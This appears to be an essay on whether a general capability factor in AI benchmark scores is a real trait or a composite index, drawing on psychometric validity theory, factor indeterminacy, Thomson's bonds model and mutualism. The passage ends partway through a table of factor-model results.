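*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) defines a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it "causally produce variation in the measurement outcomes". By this definition, a test can't measure an attribute that doesn't exist, and if the attribute exists but doesn't affect the scores, the test is measuring something else or nothing.

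On this definition, a test can correlate with an attribute without measuring it. Borsboom notes in his doctoral dissertation, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, that height and weight correlate at about 0.80, yet nobody measures height by standing on a scale. A ruler, however, measures length even when all the rods are equally long and its readings can't correlate with length because length doesn't vary. Borsboom also argues that validity doesn't come in degrees, because a test either responds to the attribute or doesn't. How precisely it responds is a separate question.

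A score can predict well without measuring any single thing. Suppose a doctor estimates a patient's risk of a heart attack by adding points for age, smoking, diabetes and a family history of heart disease. The total may predict heart attacks well. But an elderly non-smoker and a younger heavy smoker can get the same total for different reasons, and no single attribute causes all four risk factors. Calling the total "cardiac risk" only names what it predicts.

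Borsboom argues that tests designed purely for prediction will tend to combine questions that don't measure the same attribute. Suppose two questions each correlate 0.5 with an outcome. Together they account for 2 × 0.5² / (1 + *r*) of its variance, where *r* is the correlation between the questions. That is 50% if the questions are uncorrelated, but only 28% if they correlate 0.8, because each then mostly repeats the other. A tester who cares only about prediction will therefore prefer questions that correlate weakly with each other, whereas questions that measure the same attribute have to correlate.

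AI benchmarks correlate strongly, so a capability index looks more like a measurement than the cardiac score does. But the correlations could have sources other than a general capability, as in Epoch AI's "contingent" world. Realists and instrumentalists might choose different benchmarks. An instrumentalist trying to predict performance in a particular job might replace several similar mathematics benchmarks with one test that adds new information, even if it hardly correlates with the rest.

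### Differences between individuals

Even if a factor is real, it may not be a mechanism inside any one person. Borsboom and colleagues think a standard factor model can support the claim that differences in intelligence cause differences in test scores across a population, but not the claim that Einstein's intelligence caused his own score. The data usually come from many people who each took the tests once, so they show how people differ but not how any one person arrived at an answer.

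Borsboom and colleagues imagine Einstein completing the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He reads the numbers, keeps them in working memory and tries some rules. He then notices that each number is the sum of the previous two, and writes 13. This account includes perception, memory and insight, but no separate step for general intelligence. Two equally intelligent people might also fail the same question for different reasons, one because he forgets the pattern and the other because he struggles to rotate shapes in his mind.

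They also describe simulations by the psychologist Peter Molenaar and colleagues in which each person had a different structure of abilities, with one factor for some, two for others and so on. A model with one or two factors fitted the differences between people very well, even when it was wrong for most of them individually.

Height is a single dimension that describes both how people differ and how one person can change. If Einstein puts on platform shoes, he can reach the same shelf as a taller person. Borsboom and colleagues say researchers have yet to show that intelligence is also such a dimension.

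Borsboom (2015), in *What is causal about individual differences*, points out that a factor value of 1, on a standard scale with normally distributed values, means only that the person is above 84% of the population. An experimenter could reduce that value to 0 by making the person less intelligent, or by making everyone else more intelligent and leaving the person alone. Borsboom finds this purely relative interpretation unsatisfying because, for example, it makes little sense of research into genes for intelligence, but he argues that the factor model doesn't rule it out.

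For AI models, the warning means that a factor estimated from many models need not correspond to a "general capability" mechanism inside any of them. One model may solve science problems mainly by recalling facts, while another with the same factor value mainly writes and runs code. GPT-4's value on a standardised factor would also fall as stronger models were added to the data, even though GPT-4 had not changed. The ECI limits this drift by fixing the scores of two models, but that only sets the scale and doesn't identify a mechanism.

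### What the trait could be in an AI model

A realist about a general AI capability factor has to say what the trait is, and defining it as "whatever raises benchmark scores" is circular. Borsboom and colleagues acknowledge this danger for psychology, where researchers mostly can't identify latent variables independently of test scores.

Researchers can measure a model's size and training compute without benchmarks, but these are more plausibly causes of its capability than the capability itself. Size is also a poor substitute for the factor, since Ilić and Gignac found that the two correlate only moderately.

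A more promising candidate is reliability at each step of a task. Suppose any mistake ruins a task, and a model gets each step right 99% of the time. It will complete about 90% of 10-step tasks and 37% of 100-step tasks. If it gets each step right only 98% of the time, these figures fall to 82% and 13%. A small difference in one property could therefore produce large differences on long tasks in mathematics, coding and science.

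Per-step reliability is the kind of proposal a realist needs, because researchers could try to measure it separately from the benchmarks and test whether it explains benchmark scores. The proposal may well be wrong. It would not explain scores on simple factual questions, for instance, and a model might be reliable at algebra but unreliable at coding.

The best evidence would come from changing the trait. In the notation that Borsboom uses, a causal interpretation of a factor model implies that

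E(score | trait = *t*) = E(score | do(trait = *t*))

E stands for the expected value, and "do" means that someone sets the trait to *t* rather than observing it at that value. Raising the trait by one standard deviation should therefore raise each standardised score by the benchmark's loading, so the score on a benchmark with a loading of 0.9 should rise by 0.9 standard deviations.

AI developers can train a model further and test it before and after, an experiment psychologists can rarely attempt. If training made a model more reliable at each step but improved only its mathematics scores, that would be evidence against the idea that per-step reliability is the general trait. A rise in all the scores in the predicted proportions would support the idea, provided the training hadn't taught each subject separately.

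Another test is local independence, which means that scores on different benchmarks should no longer correlate among models with the same measured reliability. If they still did, reliability couldn't be the only common cause. Researchers would also need to repeat the tests on models with different designs, because a mechanism in one family of models might be missing from another.

A more modest realist could claim only that models differ in general capability and that these differences cause differences in their scores. Borsboom and colleagues suggest that a latent variable of this kind could be an emergent property that belongs to the population and not to its individual members. The modest claim is easier to defend because it doesn't require a shared mechanism. But it is less useful, since it gives no reason to expect that training one model further would raise all its scores together.

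### Would the standard disqualify useful tests?

The psychometrician Klaas Sijtsma, who also wrote a commentary on Borsboom's 2006 article, thought that latent variables were "summaries of the data and nothing more". In his view, a well-fitting model can support the hypothesis that a test measures inductive reasoning, but good fit is never enough to establish it, so researchers also have to use their judgement as more evidence comes in. Sijtsma preferred to think of psychological attributes as organising principles, which specify which behaviours go together and are useful if tests of those behaviours predict something interesting. An instrumentalist about AI could accept almost all of this.

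Sijtsma also objected that Borsboom's standard would rule out tests of the vast majority of psychological attributes. Few psychological theories are detailed enough to explain how an attribute leads someone to choose one answer over another. AI researchers likewise have no established account of how general capability would produce a benchmark score.

This objection confuses whether a test is valid with whether anyone has shown that it is. On the 2004 definition, a test can be valid before anyone understands how it works, so the missing theories mean that most tests are unproven, not that they are invalid. In his rejoinder to the commentaries, Borsboom argued that if psychologists lack the theories they need, they should try to develop them before settling for second best.

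A score can be useful without being a measurement. Borsboom proposes calling formative models "indexing" instead of measurement, and regards the choice of components as a matter of convention and usefulness. An AI capability index could be excellent by that standard, but its users could not cite general capability as the reason a model scored well.

The two sides have since moved closer together. In 2003, Borsboom and colleagues cited adaptive testing as a practice that operationalists could hardly make sense of. *Rejoinder to McNeish and Mislevy* (Sijtsma, Ellis and Borsboom, 2024) describes latent variables as "technical tools" in advanced applications such as adaptive testing. It is contrasting these tools with ways of communicating results to the people who take and use tests, so the phrase isn't a retraction of realism. But the article also accepts that a simple sum of test scores can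 be a reasonable predictor even when no latent variable model fits the data well.

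## Positions between instrumentalism and realism

Some philosophers and psychometricians think a measure should do more than predict well, but don't require that a hidden attribute cause the scores. Their positions differ in what they require besides prediction and in how much of realism they leave out.

### Meaning from a network of laws

Psychologists often test for attributes that have no agreed measure. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, imagine a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough to predict sweating, but someone who says the test measures proneness to anxiety has to rule out other explanations, such as academic ambition. Other correlations in the example support anxiety and count against ambition, since scores correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers'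 ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims.

The argument relies on what Cronbach and Meehl call a nomological network, a set of laws that connect constructs (the attributes that tests are said to measure) with one another and with observable things. The laws may be statistical, and at least some must involve observations. On this view, we say what anxiety is by stating the laws in which it occurs.

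Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, applies the idea to AI, using reasoning as the example. He starts from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which has narrow tasks at the bottom, broad abilities such as reasoning in the middle and a general factor at the top. In one small part of this network, reasoning covers continuing number sequences, judging syllogisms and planning. It should correlate with working memory and be independent of emotional intelligence. Researchers would first write down these expectations, build a benchmark for each task, combine the results into a reasoning score and check the correlations.

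This check is harder to apply to AI models because nearly all AI benchmarks correlate positively. Reasoning will almost always correlate with working memory, as expected, but also with emotional intelligence, from which it should be independent. One remedy is to state the expectations about the correlations that remain after accounting for the general factor. Suppose the loadings on that factor are 0.9 for reasoning, 0.8 for working memory and 0.7 for emotional intelligence. The factor alone then implies that reasoning correlates 0.72 with working memory and 0.63 with emotional intelligence. If the observed correlations are 0.80 and 0.63, reasoning has an extra link with working memory and none with emotional intelligence, as the network requires.

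Freiesleben prefers networks to the 2004 realist definition of validity because he finds it hard to defend the claim that a language model has reasoning as an inner attribute. Researchers who study models' inner workings have mostly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as addition or the Golden Gate Bridge. He also wants to keep using words like "reasoning" for AI because people find them useful for describing and predicting what models do.

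Networks may suit AI better than psychology, because it is easier to run one model on many benchmarks than to give the same people dozens of tests. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack complains that few psychologists have used networks to quantify validity, so the validity of many popular measures remains unknown.

Realists object that a network lets people talk about an attribute without showing that it exists. *Primacy of theory* explains that, on this view, a test can count as valid if the relations between test scores match the relations in the theory. Freiesleben replies that a real causal structure would also produce matching correlations, so realists need the same check. That is true, but passing the check is only necessary for showing that the attribute exists, and realists want to know what would be sufficient.

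A more practical problem arises when the data contradict the network. Some studies suggest that language models can reason very well despite having very poor working memory. Either the memory benchmarks are bad, or reasoning in language models doesn't depend on working memory as it does in people. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first. Cronbach and Meehl let researchers revise either the test or the theory, but require them to test the revision on fresh data. Without that rule, researchers could adjust the network to fit any result.

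Placing a general factor in a network adds a claim about which new tests should behave like the old ones. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a researcher who finds a large factor behind tests of vocabulary, arithmetic, general information and similarities, and interprets it as skill in manipulating words. A coloured-block puzzle, explained entirely in mime, then turns out to load heavily on the same factor, and the researcher has to reconsider that interpretation. A list of the tests with high loadings would have made no prediction for the puzzle to contradict. Similarly, anyone who describes an AI factor as "reasoning ability" is predicting that new reasoning benchmarks will load on it, which could be wrong.

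### Validating claims one at a time

Cronbach and Meehl wrote that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences". The psychometricians Samuel Messick and Michael Kane developed this idea into argument-based validity. In this approach, researchers validate a particular interpretation or use of a score, so the same score can support one claim but not another.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) adapts the approach to machine learning and summarises it as *M*(*F*) ∧ *A* → *I*, meaning that the measured scores of a set of models *F*, together with assumptions *A*, imply an inference *I*. Researchers state the inference, list the assumptions it needs, and look for evidence for and against each one. They then narrow the inference to what the evidence supports.

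Suppose AI model A has scored higher than model B on a set of coding benchmarks. Someone might make any of these claims:

| Claim | Type of inference | What else must be true |
|---|---|---|
| A would beat B on new questions of the same kind | Generalisation | The models have not seen the test questions, which are a large and fair sample |
| A would beat B on other coding benchmarks | Extrapolation | Results hold up across related tasks, data and scoring methods |
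| A is better at software engineering | Conceptualisation | The benchmarks cover the important parts of the job, and the scoring reflects good work |
| A company should use A | Decision | The choice serves the company's goals, is fair to different groups and does no wider harm |

Freiesleben and Zezulka examine ImageNet, a contest in labelling photographs. The best error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015, and many researchers took this as progress on image classification in general. When other researchers rebuilt the test using the original procedure, models did about 11 to 14% worse, but their ranking stayed the same. The scoring was also odd, because a model had five guesses per photograph and could get full marks for a miniature schnauzer by guessing "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan". Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims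 about which models are better, but gives a poor estimate of how often those models would be wrong elsewhere.

Claims about what models can't do also depend on assumptions. In a 2017 contest, 160 teams tried to predict outcomes for a group of 15-year-olds, including their school grades and whether their households had fallen into hardship. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best score on any outcome was 0.23. The low scores may reflect limits in the data rather than inherent unpredictability. The data covered only 4,242 families, with 12,942 pieces of information about each, and later interviews turned up relevant facts that the survey had missed. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that the contest shows only that predictions from the data usually available are likely to be poor.

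Argument-based validity doesn't settle whether general capability exists. A realist can treat "one trait causes these scores" as another inference, with unusually demanding assumptions, and an instrumentalist can decline to make it. Freiesleben and Zezulka regard the approach as complementary to realism because it concerns what people can know from scores, while realism concerns what exists. Freiesleben adds in his 2026 paper that the approach gives little help in working out what a construct like reasoning is. Kane accepted that claims about such constructs typically need a network as well.

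### Patterns that are really there

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, rejects the assumption that the question of whether beliefs exist must have a plain yes or no answer. He compares beliefs to centres of gravity, which are mathematical points rather than pieces of matter but help people understand real forces. Dennett's "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost, is just as well defined but useless. He suggests that people call centres of gravity real because they are good abstract objects, and he calls his position "mild realism".

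Dennett makes the idea precise with pictures of 900 black or white dots, which form five black bars with some random specks. Sending a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If there are few specks, sending the rule "ten black, ten white, and so on" with a list of exceptions takes fewer bits. As the specks multiply, the list grows until the rule saves nothing. He counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot copy, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

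The same test works for benchmark scores. Take 100 AI models with standardised scores on 20 benchmarks, or 2,000 scores in all. A one-factor description needs 100 factor values and 20 loadings, which cost 960 bits at 8 bits each. In return, each score takes less space, because only its distance from the factor's forecast is left to record. If the scores follow a bell curve, the saving per score is about

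½ log₂(1 / (1 − *R*²)) bits

where *R*² is the share of variance that the factor accounts for. With a share of 75%, the saving is 1 bit per score, or 2,000 bits in total, about twice the cost. With a share of 50%, it is only 1,000 bits, which barely covers the cost. By Dennett's test, the first table contains a clear general pattern and the second contains hardly any.

Dennett's position can resemble instrumentalism, but it holds that the pattern would exist even if nobody had found it or had any use for it. Whether a table of scores can be compressed is a fact about the table, and people can be wrong about it. Dennett also explains why an index predicts at all, by saying that successful prediction depends on some order in the world, a question that a strict instrumentalist does not address.

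Dennett's test does not, however, support realist claims about causes. A pattern in a table of scores doesn't produce the scores, and the table would compress equally well in Epoch AI's "deep" world of one underlying ability and in its "contingent" world of many. The test also doesn't determine how many abilities AI models have. Any description shorter than the full copy counts as a real pattern, so one factor could pass, and so could the three components that Ruan and colleagues used. Nor does compression show that a pattern will hold for the next generation of models, because a table of scores, like each of Dennett's pictures, covers only part of a much larger set of data.

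### What a model would do if it tried

The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin start from particular abilities, such as adding two-digit numbers or writing phishing emails. Roughly, they hold that a model can do a task if, under some conditions, it would reliably succeed when it tried. These conditions include the wording of the prompt and the settings that control how the model selects words. A model can therefore fail a test and still have the ability, just as someone who can spot forged vases may miss one in bad light.

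Harding and Sharadin use "trying" to mean only that the best explanation of a model's output is that it is directed at the task. They propose checking this by changing the question. A model that answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?" should answer 58 when 23 becomes 24, and should still answer 57 when asked for "the sum of 23 and 34". A model whose prompt told it to answer 57 to everything would still answer 57 after the first change, so its correct answer to the original question would be no evidence that it can add. Memorised answers are suspect for the same reason. GPT-4, for example, had largely memorised a well-known set of questions about cause and effect, so a high score on them was weak evidence of causal reasoning.

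This account goes beyond predicting scores, because it covers what a model would do in conditions that nobody has tried. It also separates ability from willingness. Harding and Sharadin argue that safety training mostly makes a model less likely to attempt harmful tasks, not less likely to succeed when it attempts them. They admit that their view has trouble with a model trained so thoroughly that no prompt could ever get it to try. Most people would say that this model had lost the ability, yet "it would succeed if it tried" might still be true. To fix this, they suggest requiring that some action actually open to the model would lead to success.

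The account leaves open what inside a model gives it an ability, and it does not by itself imply a general factor. Each ability is specific to a task, and the definition does not imply that a model able to do algebra can also write code. The positive correlations between benchmarks therefore still need an explanation. Averaging a model's abilities would give only a composite index.

The distinction between ability and performance also raises a doubt about how analysts compute the factor. Suppose two models would each solve 80% of a set of mathematics problems and 70% of a set of coding problems if they always used the required format. With the standard prompt, one model uses that format 95% of the time and the other 60%.

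| | Mathematics score | Coding score |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 76% | 67% |
| Second model | 48% | 42% |

Where a factor analyst would see a large gap in general capability, Harding and Sharadin would see equal abilities that the standard prompt brings out unequally. They recommend looking for the conditions in which each model does best instead of giving every model the same prompt.

### How temperature became a measurement

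Realists can point to at least one rough index that became a measurement. Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004) describes how scientists learned to test thermometers without simply trusting other thermometers. NYU's lecture notes on the book, also titled *Inventing Temperature*, reproduce figures for thermometers using three different liquids, which agree at the freezing and boiling points of water but not in between.

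| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 °C | 0 °C | 0 °C |
| 25 °C | 22 °C | 5 °C |
| 50 °C | 44 °C | 26 °C |
| 75 °C | 70 °C | 57 °C |
| 100 °C | 100 °C | 100 °C |

An experimenter can't find out which liquid expands evenly with temperature without already knowing the temperature. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement. AI researchers face it too, because they can't check how a benchmark score depends on capability without some other way of knowing the capability.

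In 1772, Jean-André De Luc tried to avoid this circularity by mixing hot and cold water. He expected equal amounts of freezing and boiling water to end up halfway between the two, at 40 degrees on his 80-degree scale. The mercury thermometer came closest, at 38.6, while the alcohol thermometer read 33.7 and the water thermometer 19.2. But De Luc had assumed that water needs the same amount of heat to warm by each degree. John Dalton rejected that assumption, and his theory of heat implied that the mixtures were hotter than De Luc thought.

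Henri Victor Regnault, who published his results in 1847, required only that thermometers of the same type agree with one another. Mercury thermometers failed this test because their readings depended on the type of glass. When an air thermometer showed 350 °C, two mercury thermometers made of different glass showed 354.0 °C and 360.5 °C. Air thermometers filled with air at different densities agreed to within 0.3 degrees up to about 340 °C. The test needed almost no theory of heat, only the principle that a real property has one value at a time.

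Regnault even used mercury thermometers inside his air thermometer, to correct for a little air in some thin tubes, where their errors hardly mattered. Chang calls this kind of progress "epistemic iteration", which the HPS Podcast summarizes as starting from an imperfect position and using the results to correct it. Cronbach and Meehl, who use the same history, note that the kinetic theory of heat eventually explained why mercury expands, and that the sense of touch, the original standard, became marginal.

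AI has no counterpart to the kinetic theory. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, point out that treating a score as evidence of capability assumes a theory of capability, which evaluators rarely state. The choice of theory affects the results. If two AI models answer the same number of questions correctly, a simple average gives them the same score, but an item response model can rate one higher because some questions reveal more about ability than others. AI researchers have few established laws that could show which method is better. One candidate is the relation that Ruan and colleagues found between their first component and training compute, but it differs between model families.

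Researchers can run Regnault's kind of test by comparing indices built from separate sets of similar benchmarks. Most benchmarks word each question in only one way, so researchers would also have to vary the prompts, which can distort scores much as the glass distorted mercury readings. Jo and Wilson stress that wording, settings and context shift AI scores systematically, so adding more questions in the same style won't average the errors away.

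AI researchers also have a difficulty that Regnault didn't, because developers train AI models on tasks that resemble the benchmarks, whereas water boils the same way however people measure its temperature. So a benchmark that tracked capability well one year may track it badly the next.

Even a careful version of Regnault's test might not single out one instrument. According to the NYU notes, several types of thermometer could each have been consistent and still have disagreed with one another. The same could happen with an index built from exam questions and another built from long software projects. If each were stable but they ranked models differently, AI researchers would need a theory of capability to work out whether they had two abilities to measure or one bad instrument.

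## Does successful prediction show that one trait exists?

Successful prediction is the instrumentalists' best evidence, but realists can also use it to argue that one trait exists. Researchers can use a capability index to forecast scores on benchmarks that played no part in building it, and Ruan and colleagues forecast the scores of strong AI models from those of weak ones. If nothing linked one benchmark to another, forecasts this good would be a very unlikely coincidence. Philosophers of science call this the no-miracles argument, that the best explanation of a theory's success is that the theory is at least roughly true. Here, the theory is that one trait produces the scores.

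The index's predictive success does need an explanation, but the argument is weak where it moves from "something links the benchmarks" to "one trait links them". Several quite different mechanisms could produce the same scores, and the index would forecast equally well under all of them, a problem philosophers call underdetermination. A realist needn't worry much about rival explanations that nobody has spelled out, but psychologists worked out one in detail more than a century ago.

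### Ten thousand small skills

Godfrey Thomson realised as early as 1914 that mental test data did not require Spearman's general factor (Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn, 2009, *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence*). His alternative is easy to adapt to AI.

Suppose AI models have no general trait, only 10,000 small skills (Thomson called them "bonds"), such as carrying a digit or matching the brackets in a program. Each skill varies by the same amount across models, and a model's level on one skill is independent of its level on any other. Each benchmark draws on a random share of the skills, and a model's score is the sum of its levels on those skills.

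If there are *N* skills, each with a variance of 1, a benchmark that uses a share *p* of them has a variance of *pN*. Two benchmarks with shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ have about *p*₁*p*₂*N* skills in common, and only those skills make their scores vary together. The expected correlation is therefore

*p*₁*p*₂*N* / √(*p*₁*N* × *p*₂*N*) = √(*p*₁*p*₂)

Tredoux (2025), in *A gaggle of g's*, gives the same derivation. Now let mathematics use 81% of the skills, science 64% and coding 49%.

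| Pair | Skills in common | Square root of the product of the two skill counts | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and science | 5,184 | 7,200 | 0.72 |
| Mathematics and coding | 3,969 | 6,300 | 0.63 |
| Science and coding | 3,136 | 5,600 | 0.56 |

These are exactly the correlations that loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 produced in the one-factor model. Adding a fourth benchmark doesn't distinguish the two worlds. If it uses 36% of the skills, it correlates 0.54, 0.48 and 0.42 with the others, the same as a benchmark with a loading of 0.6, so the scores also pass the check on pairs.

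Forecasts would also be just as accurate if many skills, rather than a single trait, produced the scores. A model's total across all 10,000 skills correlates √*p* with a benchmark that uses a share *p* of them, which gives 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 for the three benchmarks. A new benchmark that uses 64% of the skills would correlate 0.8 with the total, so an analyst could estimate the total from other benchmarks and use it to forecast the new scores. Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary call the two accounts "statistically indistinguishable" in *Measuring mental capacity* (2013), although the accounts differ radically on how the brain works.

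The statistician Cosma Shalizi simulated such a world in *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007). He gave 1,000 imaginary people 2,766 independent abilities and 11 tests. Each test drew on a random selection from a pool of 500 shared abilities, plus some abilities that no other test used. Only three abilities were common to all 11 tests. Factor analysis still found a general factor that accounted for 47.8% of the variance, with loadings from 0.42 to 0.96, and a standard statistical test did not reject the one-factor model. The factor's average share over 1,000 repetitions was 29%, so this was a fairly strong example.

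Shalizi thinks the biggest problem with his simulation is that a single general factor fits its results too well, because real intelligence tests fail the one-factor test that his simulated ones passed. Ilić and Gignac likewise found that a general factor alone fitted their AI benchmark data poorly. Neither a single trait nor purely random sampling fits real scores, so defenders of either explanation have to add some structure.

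Thomson's account is harder to defend when correlations are high. If benchmarks use similar shares of the skills, their average correlation roughly equals that share, so Ilić and Gignac's mean of 0.73 would imply that a typical benchmark uses nearly three-quarters of all the skills. This is hard to believe for a narrow benchmark. The psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck made a similar objection about people, citing very narrow tests with high loadings on the general factor. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017) report the objection in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* but doubt that the evidence for it is robust.

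Thomson's defenders can reply that skills need not matter equally. If a few skills account for most of the differences between AI models, and most benchmarks require them, scores will correlate strongly even when the benchmarks share little else. But the fewer skills this reply relies on, the closer it comes to the realist's view that one skill matters everywhere.

### Whether the total is a trait

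Tredoux argues that Thomson did not eliminate general ability. Every bond can help with many different tests, so the bonds are "a conjectured reservoir of general intelligence sliced and diced into pieces". The share of bonds that a test uses is likewise its loading under another name. On this view, Thomson replaced one *g* with thousands of little ones without explaining *g*.

This is partly right. In the example, the total of all 10,000 skills meets all the one-factor model's requirements for a factor. Its correlation with each benchmark equals that benchmark's loading, and among AI models with the same total, the benchmarks no longer correlate.

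But the total is a composite, so the effect of raising it depends on which skills change. Raising every skill by the same small amount would raise each benchmark in proportion to its loading, as the causal interpretation of a factor requires. However, about 335 of the skills are used only by the coding benchmark. Raising only those would increase the total and the coding score but leave mathematics and science unchanged, which could not happen if the total were a single trait that caused all the scores.

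In 1950, as Tredoux recounts, Thomson offered a compromise. He wrote that the dispute would disappear if people accepted that factors might be no more real than an average or a cost-of-living index. He added that *g* might still come to exist in the sense of being "both useful and influential in the lives of men". The next edition of his book, a year later, left this out. His 1950 view is close to treating a capability index as a composite. The sampling model gives this view some support, because it shows how a composite can predict as well as a common cause can.

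### Factor values that the scores leave open

Factor indeterminacy also leaves room for both interpretations. Even if analysts knew every loading exactly, the scores would not determine each AI model's value on the factor, because three scores per model are too few to fix four unknowns (the factor and three remainders).

*Generalized Linear Factor Score Regression* splits a factor value into a determinate part, which analysts can compute from the scores, and an indeterminate part, which can vary without affecting the fit. The determinate part's share of the variance is *S* / (1 + *S*), where *S* is the sum of λ² / (1 − λ²) over the benchmarks and λ is each benchmark's loading. For loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, *S* is 4.26 + 1.78 + 0.96 = 7.00, so the share is 0.875.

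The other 0.125 of the factor's variance can come from any variable that does not correlate with the three scores. Reversing the sign of that variable for every AI model gives a second set of factor values that fits equally well. The two sets correlate at 0.875 − 0.125 = 0.75, the lowest correlation possible between two admissible sets. A typical AI model's two values differ by about 0.7 standard deviations.

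The lowest possible correlation rises with the number of benchmarks. If every loading is 0.8, it is about 0.75 with four benchmarks, 0.89 with ten and 0.97 with forty. Ward's *Factor Indeterminacy in Generalizability Theory* shows that, for repeated measurements of the same thing, the lowest correlation is also a lower-bound estimate of reliability, the consistency of the measurements.

Statisticians can remove the indeterminacy by specifying a full probability distribution for the latent variable, provided that enough suitable tests depend on it. *Intervention and Identifiability in Latent Variable Modelling* takes this approach. Each AI model then has a definite expected value, with some uncertainty around it, which is all a forecaster needs. A realist can treat the uncertainty as ignorance of the model's true value. But the distribution doesn't determine what that value measures. In a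 world with one trait, that trait is an admissible set of factor values, as is the total of the 10,000 skills in Thomson's world. Analysts in both worlds would publish the same estimates.

### Bottlenecks and mutual help

Thomson never specified what his bonds were. Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway's process overlap theory (2016) replaces them with processes that psychologists have studied. Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021), in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, explain that some of these processes control attention and help with many kinds of test, while others are specific to one kind of material, such as verbal or spatial. No single process is necessary for every question on every test.

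The theory assumes that a correct answer requires every kind of process involved to succeed. The chance of a correct answer is the product of each process's chance of success, so strength in one area can't make up for weakness in another. If a person's attention is adequate on 60% of a test's questions, their expected score can't exceed 60%, however good their spatial skills are. In AI models, the ability to keep track of instructions during a long task might play a similar role. A model that did this badly would lose marks on many benchmarks at once, which would look like low general capability.

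Mutualism, which van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006, explains the correlations by how abilities grow. Each ability has its own limit, *K*, and the limits are uncorrelated across people. But growth in one ability helps others to grow, as when a larger vocabulary helps a child to reason. Once growth stops, the level of ability *i* is

*xᵢ* = *Kᵢ* + Σ *Mᵢⱼ* *xⱼ*

where *Mᵢⱼ* is the strength of the help that ability *i* gets from ability *j*. Suppose there are three abilities, their limits vary equally, and every *M* is 0.2. The final levels then all correlate at 0.50, although the limits don't correlate at all. A one-factor model in which all three loadings are 0.71 gives the same correlations. van der Maas and colleagues report the general result that mutualism with equal interactions and a one-factor model with equal loadings imply exactly the same covariances.

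Mutualism could occur in AI during training, for instance if learning to program helped a model learn mathematics. Whether that would count as a general trait depends on how strict the realist's standard is. Guyon, Falissard and Kop (2017), in *Modeling Psychological Attributes in Psychology*, argue that a psychological attribute can be real as a stable state that emerges from many interacting processes, without being a separate entity in the brain. Borsboom's standard is stricter because it requires the attribute to cause the test scores, and in mutualism the individual abilities cause them.

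### Causes that human test-takers do not have

Benchmark scores also have sources of correlation that psychologists rarely face. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that AI models are not independent draws from a population, because developers design each one to improve on earlier ones. That improvement alone can produce a strong correlation between benchmarks. Suppose two benchmarks are uncorrelated within each of two equally large generations of AI models, but the newer generation averages two standard deviations higher on both. Across all the models, the benchmarks would then correlate at 0.50.

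Krakauer also mentions overlapping training data. Differences in how much of this data AI models learned from, or in how well developers cleaned it, could raise or lower many of a model's scores together. Data that every model had seen equally could not explain why some score higher than others.

The choice of benchmarks matters too. Benchmark designers know what current AI models can do, and people have little reason to keep using a test that no longer distinguishes between those models. Shalizi describes a related circularity in psychology, where researchers validate new intelligence tests by correlating them with old ones and then cite the correlations as evidence for *g*. If AI researchers dismissed benchmarks that ranked well-known models in an unexpected order, they would create some of the positive manifold themselves.

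Krakauer distinguishes a "mechanistic" general factor, which reflects a shared way of making inferences, from a "statistical" one, which reflects shared training data or the tendency of later models to be better. His candidates for the shared mechanism are the transformer, the neural network design behind most language models, and the training objective of predicting text. Like shared data, a design or objective common to all the models can't by itself explain their differences, although differences in how well each model uses it might.

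To decide between the two, Krakauer removed the first principal component from the scores and looked at the correlations that remained. He would count it as evidence for a mechanism if the same benchmarks grouped together in different periods. He compared AI models released from March 2023 to March 2024 with those released in the following six months, and he calls the results mixed. The correlation between school word problems and PhD-level science questions was −0.74 in the earlier period and −0.77 in the later one, but the correlation between competition mathematics and the same science questions fell from 0.92 to 0.13.

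Krakauer's evidence is weaker than that verdict suggests. His main four-benchmark comparison included only eight AI models in the earlier period and seven in the later one. Removing the component also creates negative correlations. When five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the component, the remaining correlations must average about −0.25, whatever the models are like. The average across all of Krakauer's models was −0.24. The fact that most of the correlations are negative is therefore uninformative, though it could still be informative to see which pairs of benchmarks remain positively correlated and which become negatively correlated.

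### What happens when model size is removed

Kearns suspected that the general factor was mostly a stand-in for model size. He used a public leaderboard's scores for 4,395 AI models, ranging from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters, on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard. The subtasks include detecting sarcasm, evaluating logical expressions and tracking shuffled objects. For each subtask, he fitted an S-shaped curve that predicted a model's score from the logarithm of its size, then subtracted the prediction from its actual score.

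After accounting for model size, the mean rank correlation between subtasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. The largest eigenvalue, which measures the variance captured by the first component, fell from 11.70 to 9.34, or from about 62% to 49% of the total. Size therefore explains some of the positive manifold, but most of it remains.

Kearns then proposed a "structured capabilities model", in which size affects several capabilities and the capabilities affect the scores. Each capability is a weight times the logarithm of size, plus a deviation specific to the AI model. He also transformed the scores to allow for S-shaped curves and for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. The table shows how much of the subtasks' shared variance each of the largest factors accounts for.

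| Statistical model | Scores | Includes size? | Largest factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard factor model | Original | No | 72%, 16% |
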